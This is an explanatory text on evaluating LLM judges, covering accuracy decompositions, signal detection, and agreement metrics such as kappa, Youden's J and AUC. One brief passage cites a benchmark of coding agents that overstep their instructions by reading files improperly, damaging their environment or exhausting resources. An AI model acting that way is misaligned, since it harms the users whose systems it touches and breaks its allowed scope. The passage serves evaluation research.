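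Stereotype accuracy measures how well a judge's scores reflect which criteria generally receive high scores, regardless of the output. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges score customer-support conversations handled by 17 models. When the judges' scores were averaged, every model scored highest on compliance with safety rules, one of the five criteria. A judge that had learned this pattern could reproduce it without reading any of the conversations.

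Laskar and colleagues had no gold scores, so they couldn't check whether the pattern was right. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) could make this check in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* because people had scored the same calls. They compared human and LLM averages on ten measures of how well voice agents handled customers. For retail calls, the human averages correlated 0.91 with GPT-4.1's and 0.94 with GPT-5's across the ten measures. For telecom calls, the correlations were only 0.30 and 0.59. These are in effect Cronbach's stereotype correlations. Much of the disagreement on telecom calls was about safety. People gave the agents an average of 0.99 for avoiding irreversible actions, while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.20.

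The retail figures are inflated because one of the ten measures, a count of conversational turns, has much larger values than the rest. Without it, GPT-4.1's figure falls from 0.91 to about 0.70. Even a correlation of 0.94 between averages doesn't show whether the judge could tell a well-handled call from a badly handled one.

Differential accuracy is how well a judge identifies which outputs stand out on which criteria. In Laskar and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4-nano scored 0.30 higher than Qwen3.5-9B on average over the five criteria. It led by 0.65 on communication but trailed by 0.14 on the correct use of tools. If these were gold scores, a judge that detected only the overall difference between the models would put GPT-5.4-nano ahead by 0.30 on every criterion. A judge would need differential accuracy to detect that Qwen3.5-9B is relatively good with tools.

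### Two judges and nine scores

Suppose three outputs have gold scores from 0 to 10 for politeness, correctness and frankness, in that order, and two judges score them.

| Output | Gold scores | Judge S | Judge H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 6, 5 | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 4, 3 |
| 2 | 7, 6, 5 | 8, 6, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 7, 6, 2 | 8, 6, 4 | 5, 4, 0 |

Judge S gives every output the same scores, which happen to be the gold averages for the three criteria. Judge H gives every gold score minus 2. To find their components, we first split the gold scores. The overall average is 6, and politeness, correctness and frankness average 8, 6 and 4, so the criteria depart from the overall average by +2, 0 and −2. The outputs average 7, 6 and 5, so they depart from it by +1, 0 and −1. What remains is peculiar to one output on one criterion:

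| Output | Output's departure from 6 | Remainder, politeness | Remainder, correctness | Remainder, frankness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Output 3's frankness score, for example, is 6 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 2. All three outputs scored 6 for correctness, but their remainders differ because the outputs differ in overall quality. A 6 is a relative weakness for output 1, which is the best overall, and a relative strength for output 3.

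The squares of S's nine errors add up to 12, so its mean squared error is 12/9, or 1.33. (This is Cronbach's D² divided by the number of criteria, to give the error per score.) S has the right overall average and the right average for each criterion, so its elevation and stereotype accuracy terms are zero. It gives each output an average of 6 when the real averages are 7, 6 and 5, which adds (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, to the error. Its remainders are all zero, but six of the nine real ones are 1 or −1, which adds 6/9, or 0.67. H is wrong by 2 on every score.

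| | Judge S | Judge H |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0 | 4.00 |
| Differential elevation | 0.67 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | 0.67 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| Correlation with gold over all nine scores | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Judge S's mean squared error is a third of judge H's, even though S treats all outputs alike and H ranks them perfectly. H has the higher correlation, but S's correlation of 0.82 would still pass for a strong result in most studies of LLM judges.

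The 0.82 comes from the gold scores, whose variance is 4.00, of which 2.67 lies between the criteria. A judge that gives every output the average score for each criterion always has a correlation equal to the square root of that share, here √(2.67/4.00). Such a judge can also get a sizable correlation on real data. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of over 21,000 chatbot responses that people scored from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Coherence averaged 3.64 and complexity 1.70, with the other three in between. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, a judge that gave every response the five averages would correlate about 0.58 with all the scores pooled together.

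Which judge is more useful depends on the task. If an output needs an average of at least 5 to pass, all three outputs pass by the gold scores and by S's scores, but only output 1 passes by H's. However, only H can choose the best of the three. Adding 2 to H's scores would also remove all its error, while adding a constant to S's scores wouldn't make S distinguish between outputs.

### A regression with two slopes

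Biesanz's social accuracy model suggests a second way to analyze the same table. With outputs and criteria in place of people and traits, its equation becomes

yₒᵢ = b₀ + b₁(x̄ᵢ − x̄) + b₂(xₒᵢ − x̄ᵢ) + error

Because both predictors average zero, b₀ is the judge's average score. S follows the typical profile exactly and ignores every departure from it, so its b₁ is 1 and its b₂ is 0. Both of H's slopes are 1, and its leniency or severity appears only in b₀, which is 4, compared with a gold average of 6.

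The slopes are easy to interpret for these two judges, but b₂ combines two abilities that Cronbach treated separately. Two more judges illustrate the difference. Judge G correctly judges the criterion averages and which outputs are better overall, but not each output's particular strengths and weaknesses. It scores the outputs [9, 7, 5], [8, 6, 4] and [7, 5, 3]. Judge P correctly judges the criterion averages and each output's particular strengths and weaknesses, but not which outputs are better overall. It scores them [9, 5, 4], [7, 6, 5] and [8, 7, 3].

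| Judge | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | Differential elevation | Differential accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| H | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| P | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |

G and P have the same slopes, the same mean squared error (0.67) and the same pooled correlation with gold (0.91), but each captures differences that the other misses. We can tell them apart by splitting the second predictor into two, the output's overall departure (x̄ₒ − x̄) and the remainder x′ₒᵢ. G then has slopes of 1 and 0 on these, and P has slopes of 0 and 1.

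Unlike Cronbach's terms, the slopes don't add up to the total error, so they can't show how much of it comes from each source. If a judge's scores scatter at random around the right values, the differential accuracy term grows but b₂ stays at about 1. The regression handles missing scores better, though, because Cronbach's terms add up to the total error only when the table is complete.

Judge G is an extreme case of halo, because its general impression of an output determines everything it adds to the criterion averages. Halo is harder to recognize in real data, since good outputs are often good in several ways. In Wang and colleagues' data, helpfulness and correctness correlate 0.94, and an accurate judge's scores should too. To detect halo, we should therefore compare the correlations among a judge's scores on different criteria with those among the gold scores. *LLM Judges Can Encode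 More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for judges of summaries, using an agreement coefficient between each pair of criteria. The coefficients' absolute values averaged 0.27 for experts, 0.34 for Gemma 3 and 0.21 for Qwen 3.5. Gemma's scores on different criteria therefore moved together more than the experts' did, as we would expect with halo, and Qwen's moved together less.

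### Choosing the cases and the criteria

Many judges score only one thing, such as whether an output is harmful. With one criterion, there are no differences between criteria to judge, either on average or for a particular output, so the stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy terms vanish. Elevation and differential elevation remain, and differential elevation is now just discrimination between outputs.

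When yes-or-no labels are scored as 1 and 0, the mean squared error equals the error rate. This is 0.105 for the imaginary judge from earlier, which flagged 135 of 1,000 outputs when 50 were harmful. Elevation accounts for (0.135 − 0.050)², or 0.007, and discrimination for the remaining 0.098. For the judge that always answers "safe", the two terms are 0.0025 and 0.0475, so the judge that finds 40 of the 50 harmful outputs has a larger discrimination error than the judge that finds none.

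This follows from Cronbach's rule about spread. The first judge's verdicts correlate 0.45 with the gold labels, which is too low to justify scores as far apart as 0 and 1, but the judge can't choose anything in between when the format is yes-or-no. Still, 30% of the outputs it flagged were harmful, against about 1% of the others. If we replace its verdicts with those two probabilities, its error falls to 0.038, below the 0.0475 from assigning every output the base rate of 5%. The size of a component can therefore be misleading by itself and should be reported with the correlation.

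When outputs are scored on several criteria, it matters whether a higher score is better on each one. Cronbach noted that a person's average over all the items may be very important if it reflects how desirable that person is, but may mean nothing in other tests. In Wang and colleagues' data, helpfulness correlates only 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. An average over all five criteria would partly measure how long-winded a response is, and a judge could be accurate about that average without knowing which responses are good. An error rate has to be reversed before it is averaged with measures where higher is better.

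The decomposition also depends on what we count as a case and what as a criterion. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares LLM estimates of how acceptable people in various societies find 150 everyday scenarios with survey results. Its measures include the correlation across scenarios within a society and the correlation across societies for a single scenario. If societies are the cases, a model shows stereotype accuracy when it correctly estimates which behavior people disapprove of nearly everywhere. If scenarios are the cases, it does so when it correctly estimates which societies are more permissive in general. Swapping cases and criteria swaps the differential elevation and stereotype accuracy terms and leaves the other two unchanged. After this swap, Judge S's failure to distinguish better outputs from worse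 ones would count as a stereotype error.

For AI outputs, the more common choice is whether to count a single output or a whole model as one case. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports both. Over 300 single outputs, the correlation between human and LLM ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. It was substantially higher over the averages of the 25 models. Researchers had picked the 300 outputs to cover a wide range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. Someone who wants to filter individual outputs needs the lower, single-output correlations.

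### Noise

The differential accuracy term contains whatever the other three terms leave over, including noise. If a judge scores the same output twice and gives it a 6 and then an 8, part of the difference between its scores and the gold scores is chance. The people who give the gold scores are inconsistent in the same way. With only one score in each cell of the table, a real tendency to misjudge one output on one criterion can't be distinguished from a random error. The Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter makes the same point about benchmarks, where researchers can't separate a model's peculiar success on one question from noise unless they repeat the trial.

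Noise also falls unevenly on the components. If every score carries independent noise with variance v, then with N outputs and k criteria the expected additions to the mean squared error are

- v/(Nk) for elevation
- v(N − 1)/(Nk) for differential elevation
- v(k − 1)/(Nk) for stereotype accuracy
- v(N − 1)(k − 1)/(Nk) for differential accuracy

With 500 outputs and five criteria, about 80% of the noise goes into differential accuracy, 20% into differential elevation and less than 0.2% into stereotype accuracy. A judge with perfect knowledge and a noise variance of 0.5 would have a differential accuracy error of 0.40 and almost no stereotype accuracy error. Anyone comparing the raw terms would wrongly conclude that this judge knows what is typical but can't tell outputs apart.

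Researchers can correct for a judge's noise if it scores the same outputs more than once. Half the average squared difference between two runs estimates the noise variance of one run, and averaging n runs divides that variance by n. But *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated runs of one prompt capture only the randomness in how a model generates text. To find out whether the scores also depend on how the instructions are worded, researchers have to vary the wording.

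For the gold scores, the repetitions come from different raters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, works with SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers scored 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 news articles on four criteria. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated 0.605 with the experts' average on consistency and 0.594 on relevance, so it seems about equally good at both. But the experts agreed with one another much less about relevance. The reliability of their average, which is 1 when there is no noise, was 0.96 for consistency and 0.71 for relevance. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the reliability gives 0.62 for consistency and 0.70 for relevance, so the judge may well be better at relevance. (The judge needs no correction of its own, because Narayanan calculated its scores directly from the model's probabilities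 for each rating and so avoided run-to-run noise.)

This correction doesn't help if the raters who produced the gold scores never distinguished between criteria. Borman checked for this problem before he used his experts' ratings as true scores. On an index of how reliably raters saw different strengths in different people, his experts scored 0.57 and 0.58 for the two jobs, while the median in the earlier studies he reviewed was 0.15. With gold scores like those in most of the earlier studies, even an excellent judge would show little differential accuracy. The correction also removes only random disagreement, so any error that the raters share remains.

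### The procedure

1. Decide what the judge, the cases and the criteria are. The judge is a model together with its prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), all 60 combinations of model and settings were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate, but a longer, more detailed prompt cut the measured rate of leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%. Use the same criteria for every output, all on the same scale and with higher scores meaning better. A rubric written for one particular prompt won't do, because its criteria have no averages across other outputs.

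2. Collect a fully crossed set of scores, in which the judge and the gold raters score every output on every criterion. Ask the judge about one criterion at a time if halo is a concern, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main runs. If the judge will score the whole rubric at once in actual use, test it that way too. Keep each rater's scores, and give each output its own identifier. Narayanan warns that one public copy of SummEval contains only averaged scores, and that the usual identifier belongs to the article, so anyone who relies on it alone turns 1,600 summaries into 100.

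3. Run the judge at least twice on every output, and more often with different wordings of the prompt if the conclusion should hold for more than one wording. Get at least two independent gold ratings for each score.

4. Average the repeated scores in each cell. Calculate the overall, output and criterion averages for the judge and for gold, then the four terms, each divided by the number of criteria. They should add up exactly to the mean squared error. If they don't, some scores are missing or the calculation is wrong.

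5. Estimate the noise variance left in the averaged scores, for the judge and for gold, and subtract each component's expected share of it. With a small sample the result can be negative, which means that the data can't distinguish that component from zero.

6. Report the direction of the elevation gap, and put the two spreads and the correlation beside each of the other components. For differential accuracy there is one correlation per criterion. If a judge gives every output the same score, software will report the correlation as undefined. Record that the judge made no distinctions, and don't drop it from the average. If it's the gold scores that don't vary, no judge can show any discrimination there.

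7. Resample the outputs with replacement, perhaps 2,000 times, and repeat the calculations each time to get an interval for every figure. Outputs that share a prompt should stay together, as when Narayanan resampled whole articles with all their summaries. To compare two judges, calculate the difference between them within each resample. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the 95% intervals for the two judges' average errors were far apart, at 25.67 to 29.89 points for Llama and 16.96 to 20.45 for Qwen. Their correlations with human ratings had intervals of 0.15 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.49, so the study gives good evidence that Llama makes larger errors but little evidence that it is worse at telling outputs apart.

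8. Repeat the analysis on new outputs and, if possible, new criteria. Resampling outputs can't show how a judge would do on other criteria, and a stereotype correlation over three or five criteria rests on only three or five points. Cronbach recommended two independent sets of both items and people for this kind of study.

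## Which metrics for yes-or-no verdicts measure discrimination?

Only two of Cronbach's components apply to a judge's yes-or-no verdicts: elevation (whether it flags too many or too few outputs) and discrimination (whether it flags the right ones). A metric that isolates discrimination shouldn't change when the same judge evaluates cases with a different base rate, or when the judge becomes stricter or more lenient without getting better at telling cases apart.

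Few popular metrics meet both conditions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and lists the agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and correlation with human ratings among the usual checks on an LLM judge. The agreement rate and kappa change with both the base rate and the judge's strictness.

### When the base rate moves

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases that two raters label the same way. If one rater supplies the gold labels, raw agreement equals accuracy and has the same weakness. A judge that always answers "safe" scores 95% when 95% of the cases are safe.

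The *F1 score* leaves out the true negatives that make this possible. It combines sensitivity with *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The judge in the earlier four-cell table has a TP of 40, an FP of 95 and an FN of 10, so its F1 is 0.43. The always-"safe" judge has an F1 of 0. Collot and colleagues object that F1 depends on which label we call positive. If we count "safe" as positive, the always-"safe" judge scores 0.97, while the other judge, which finds 40 of the 50 harmful outputs, scores 0.94.

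*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In the four-cell table, 5% of the gold labels and 13.5% of the judge's verdicts are "harmful". Two raters who independently chose "harmful" at those rates would agree on 0.05 × 0.135 + 0.95 × 0.865, or about 83%, of cases. The judge agrees with the gold labels on 89.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.39. A judge that always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero.

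*Krippendorff's alpha* makes a similar correction using disagreement. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement we would expect if we pooled all the raters' labels and reassigned them at random. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with graded scales. For two raters and yes-or-no labels, it is usually close to kappa, and here it is 0.37.

*Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals the share of harmful outputs a judge flags minus the share of safe outputs it flags. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1)/2, so the two metrics always rank judges in the same order. The judge in the table has a J of 0.70 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

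Suppose this judge keeps its sensitivity of 0.80 and its specificity of 0.90 while the base rate changes. The last two columns use OpenAI's rates for difficult prompts and for ordinary traffic:

| Metric | Base rate 50% | 5% | 21% (difficult prompts) | 0.063% (ordinary traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
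| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A kappa of 0.70 would pass for good agreement and a kappa of 0.01 for none at all, yet the judge is equally good at telling harmful from safe in both cases. Some algebra shows where the difference comes from. If p is the base rate and q is the share of outputs that the judge flags, then

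κ = J × 2p(1 − p) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

The fraction equals 1, making kappa equal to J, when half the outputs are positive or when the judge flags as many outputs as are actually positive. When a behavior is rare, the fraction is below 1 for a judge that flags too many outputs and above 1 for a judge that flags too few. Kappa therefore mixes discrimination with elevation, and the mixture depends on the base rate.

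Researchers disagree about what to do with kappa when one label is rare. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), which tests judges of chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, prefers kappa to F1, arguing that kappa handles imbalance better. This is partly right, because a judge that always gives the more common label gets a kappa of zero, whichever label we call positive. But the table shows that kappa changes with the balance of labels, so its values aren't comparable between datasets with different balances.

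J is preferable to kappa mainly because it doesn't change with the base rate. Collot and colleagues reject kappa altogether for a different reason. They argue that it measures consistency between two raters, and that a correction for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. Their argument has two weaknesses. Gold labels are often opinions rather than known truth, and J also corrects for chance, since it is zero for a judge that guesses.

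J can still change between sets if sensitivity or specificity changes, as may happen when a set with more violations also has violations that are easier to spot. A judge can also get a J above zero without reading the outputs, by flagging whole categories of prompts where violations are more common.

### When the threshold moves

A judge can also become stricter or more lenient. *Signal detection theory* separates strictness from the ability to tell harmful outputs from safe ones. It assumes that each output gives the judge some amount of evidence of harm, and that the judge answers "harmful" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Harmful outputs give more evidence on average than safe ones, but the two distributions overlap.

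The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d-prime* (d′). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them is the *criterion* (c). If H is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and F is the share of safe outputs that it flags, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the judge in the four-cell table, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is 0.22. The positive c means that the judge leans slightly towards "safe". (Signal detection researchers call d′ "sensitivity", but it is a different quantity from the sensitivity in the four-cell table, which is H.)

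We can now move the threshold and leave d′ alone. At a base rate of 5%, the same judge would get these results:

| | Lenient about flagging | As in the four-cell table | Strict about flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Safe outputs flagged | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Criterion c | −0.54 | 0.22 | 1.26 |
| Raw agreement | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| F1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
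| Cohen's kappa | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |

Raw agreement, F1 and kappa are all highest for the strict version, which misses more than half of the harmful outputs. J is highest for the middle one. Under these assumptions, J does not depend on the base rate, but it does depend on the threshold: it is highest when c is zero and falls as the threshold moves away in either direction.

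The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is another metric that doesn't depend on the judge's threshold. When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, any cutoff can convert the scores into yes-or-no verdicts. The ROC curve plots the share of harmful outputs flagged against the share of safe outputs flagged at every cutoff. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change it.

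If a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the curve has a single point between its two corners. The area under the straight lines joining these three points equals balanced accuracy, so an "AUC" calculated from verdicts still depends on the threshold. This area would be 0.85 for the judge in the four-cell table, while the signal detection model implies an area of 0.93 for the judge's underlying evidence. Collot and colleagues report that J correlated 0.88 with AUC in their data, but only 0.56 with F1.

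In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found LLM judges whose strictness depended on how the work was presented. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the customer's requirements. The judges were always shown the evidence of any error. Chen and colleagues varied the accompanying account of how the recommending model had checked its work, from no account to a long one in which the model claimed to have verified everything.

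The judges caught almost every error in every condition, from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the longest. But the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. If this judge also caught nearly all the errors, its J fell from about 0.4 to less than 0.05. Chen and colleagues interpret the change as a shift in the criterion. The three open-weight models accounted for most of the change, and two Claude Opus models showed very little.

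There is good evidence that long accounts made some judges more suspicious, but it can't establish that d′ stayed the same. A judge that catches 99.9% of errors has a d′ about 0.76 higher than one that catches 99% with the same false alarm rate, and 19 recommendation tasks are far too few to tell those two rates apart. At rates of exactly 0% or 100%, d′ is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the counts slightly before calculating it.

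The formulas also assume that the evidence is normally distributed and equally spread for harmful and safe cases. Testing this assumption requires scores at several cutoffs, because one pair of rates isn't enough. Researchers also can't always move the criterion by itself. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used 168,000 trials with three language models to test whether temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, acts like a change of criterion. Raising the temperature moved the criterion but also increased the AUC, partly because temperature changes the models' answers as well as their confidence in them.

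### Two judges, two verdicts on which is better

Collot and colleagues' main example is the earlier pair of judges that labeled the same 1,000 cases, 83 of them violations. Kappa, d′ and c in this table are calculated from the published counts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 63 | 47 |
| False positives | 133 | 69 |
| True negatives | 784 | 848 |
| False negatives | 20 | 36 |
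| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| d′ | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Criterion c | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Accuracy, F1 and kappa rank B higher. J and balanced accuracy rank A higher, and Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge. The two are nearly tied on d′, differing by 0.16. With only 83 violations, the standard error of that difference is larger, at about 0.22 if we treat the two judges' errors as independent.

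The judges differ mainly in their thresholds, and B needs stronger evidence before it flags a case. If B lowered its threshold to match A's, the signal detection model predicts that it would catch 73% of violations, flag 16% of the other cases, and have a J of 0.57, closing about two-thirds of the gap in J. B's higher kappa is also due to its threshold. At B's threshold, A would have a kappa of about 0.47, compared with B's 0.42. Under this model, A is slightly better at telling violations from other cases, and a developer who could adjust the prompt or the cutoff would have little reason to choose either judge for its current threshold.

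If nobody can adjust the threshold, the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Judge A finds 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, so A is better if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy weights the two mistakes equally, whatever their consequences. J weights a miss about 11 times as heavily as a false alarm, only because there are 11 times as many safe cases as violations.

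In a second example from Collot and colleagues, the metrics diverge even more. Of 1,000 cases, 200 are positive. Judge A finds 50 of them with 20 false alarms, while judge B finds 40 with none. A has the higher J, 0.225 to 0.20, and Collot and colleagues again call A the better judge. But B raised no false alarms on the 800 negative cases, which suggests that it tells the cases apart very well and sets its threshold much too high. With the usual adjustment for zero counts, B's d′ is about 2.4 and A's about 1.3. Even if B's true false-alarm rate were 3 in 800, near the highest rate compatible with having seen none, its d′ would be about 1.8. With a lower threshold, B might well have the higher J too.

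Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. In each scenario, they scored the judges on a golden set, picked the best judge according to each metric, and checked whether that judge also ranked the five models most accurately.

| Metric used to choose | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
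|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The loss from using balanced accuracy also grew least when violations were rare in the golden set, whereas the loss from using accuracy more than doubled between balanced sets and sets where violations were very rare. More gold labels helped every metric at first, but the benefit leveled off after one or two thousand labels.

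The ordering is believable, since J is the factor by which a judge shrinks the true differences between models. The percentages are harder to apply to real judges. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's hit rate and false-positive rate at random between 0 and 1, which makes half the judges worse than guessing. Seven in eight scenarios contain at least one such judge, and it would tend to rank the models backwards. Much of the simulation therefore tests whether a metric avoids judges that no developer would consider. It also leaves out kappa and d′, so it gives no evidence that J beats either of them. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree about the sample sizes, but the advantage of balanced accuracy appears across a wide range of them.)

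### Why does 85% agreement become a kappa of 0.48?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) contains the largest published comparison of agreement with kappa. The researchers collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks, all of which ask the judge to pick the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts have compared, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

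A kappa of 0.48 is suspiciously low for 85% agreement. If the answers appear in random order, each of two options is right about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa should be (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.70. Norman and colleagues explain their result with a chance level of one-third, because MT-Bench also allows ties, but a lower chance level would raise kappa, to 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%, which is impossible with labels as balanced as they describe.

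The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues say their agreement figure excludes comparisons that humans called ties, but they don't say that kappa does. The numbers fit if kappa includes ties. Suppose humans call 20% of comparisons ties, the judge never does, and the judge agrees with the humans on 85% of the rest. Agreement over all comparisons is then 68%, chance agreement is 40%, and kappa is 0.47.

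Other results support this explanation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one-half without ties and one-third with them, the kappas are 0.70 and 0.49. LLM judges also seem to call ties rarely. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), which uses a different set of comparisons, GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn queries ties.

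RewardBench, another of Norman and colleagues' benchmarks, is a further check because every pair has a preferred and a rejected answer. With two balanced options, the gap between agreement and kappa should equal the rate of disagreement. On RewardBench, disagreement averages about 9 points and the reported gap averages about 10. On MT-Bench, the same calculation gives an expected gap of 17 points, but the reported gap is 39. More than half of the MT-Bench gap therefore seems to come from the treatment of ties, not from the correction for chance.

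Reluctance to call ties reflects where a judge sets its threshold, so the lower kappa it causes doesn't show that the judge can't tell a better answer from a worse one. The humans in the 2023 paper agreed with one another 63% of the time when ties counted, which implies a kappa of about 0.44. A judge with a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench therefore does about as well as another person would.

Norman and colleagues' other findings don't depend on this comparison. On JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one, the same 21 judges had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A developer who chose a judge by its MT-Bench rank could therefore end up with one of the worst of the 21 at recognizing correct answers.

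In the same study, two judges were almost perfectly consistent when prompts were repeated, yet favored one answer position. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers presented every pair in both orders, it chose the answer in its favored position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose its favored position about 62% of the time. This bias is an error of threshold, since the judge needs less evidence to choose an answer in one position than in the other. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal the bias, because it affects each repetition in the same way.

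### When agreement is high and alpha is negative

RewardBench also shows how a chance-corrected metric can fail completely. Its standard loading procedure puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so every gold label is "A". Kappa is then zero for every judge, even one that gets every pair right only by recognizing the better answer, because agreement can't exceed the level expected from the label frequencies alone. J can't be computed, because there are no "B" cases on which to measure specificity. After Norman and colleagues randomized the order, kappas on the same benchmark ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

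This can happen even when labels aren't identical. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, 2026), people and LLM judges rated replies to hate speech from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Almost every English reply was fluent, so almost every rating for grammatical correctness was a 5. On this quality, the human raters gave the same score in 96.0% of comparisons, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.02. Between the humans and the LLM judges, exact agreement was 97.0% and alpha was −0.01.

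A yes-or-no example makes the arithmetic plain. Two raters look at 100 outputs, and each flags two of them:

| Overlap between the two raters' flags | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | −0.02 |
| One output | 98% | 0.49 |
| Both outputs | 100% | 1.00 |

In the first row, chance agreement is 96.08%, and the raters agree slightly less often than that. The negative kappa correctly describes these labels, because neither rater's flags help predict the other's. But it is very weak evidence about the raters' ability, since kappa would rise to about 0.5 if one rater moved a single flag to an output that the other had flagged.

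The same problem affects judges of AI agents. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels for improper file reading, but −0.01 for damage to the system's environment and −0.02 for exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the two low kappas to the rarity of both behaviors. Rarity explains why a few disagreements could push kappa below zero, but it is not evidence that the judge would recognize these behaviors if they were more common. The benchmark's average kappa of 0.30 over four behaviors therefore combines two informative values with two that provide little information about the judge.

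Some researchers respond by adding or substituting other metrics. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa, so readers can at least recognize the problem. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa on its skewed validation sets and reports raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK is only raw agreement rescaled, to 2Pₒ − 1 for two labels. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, and its estimate becomes small when one label dominates.

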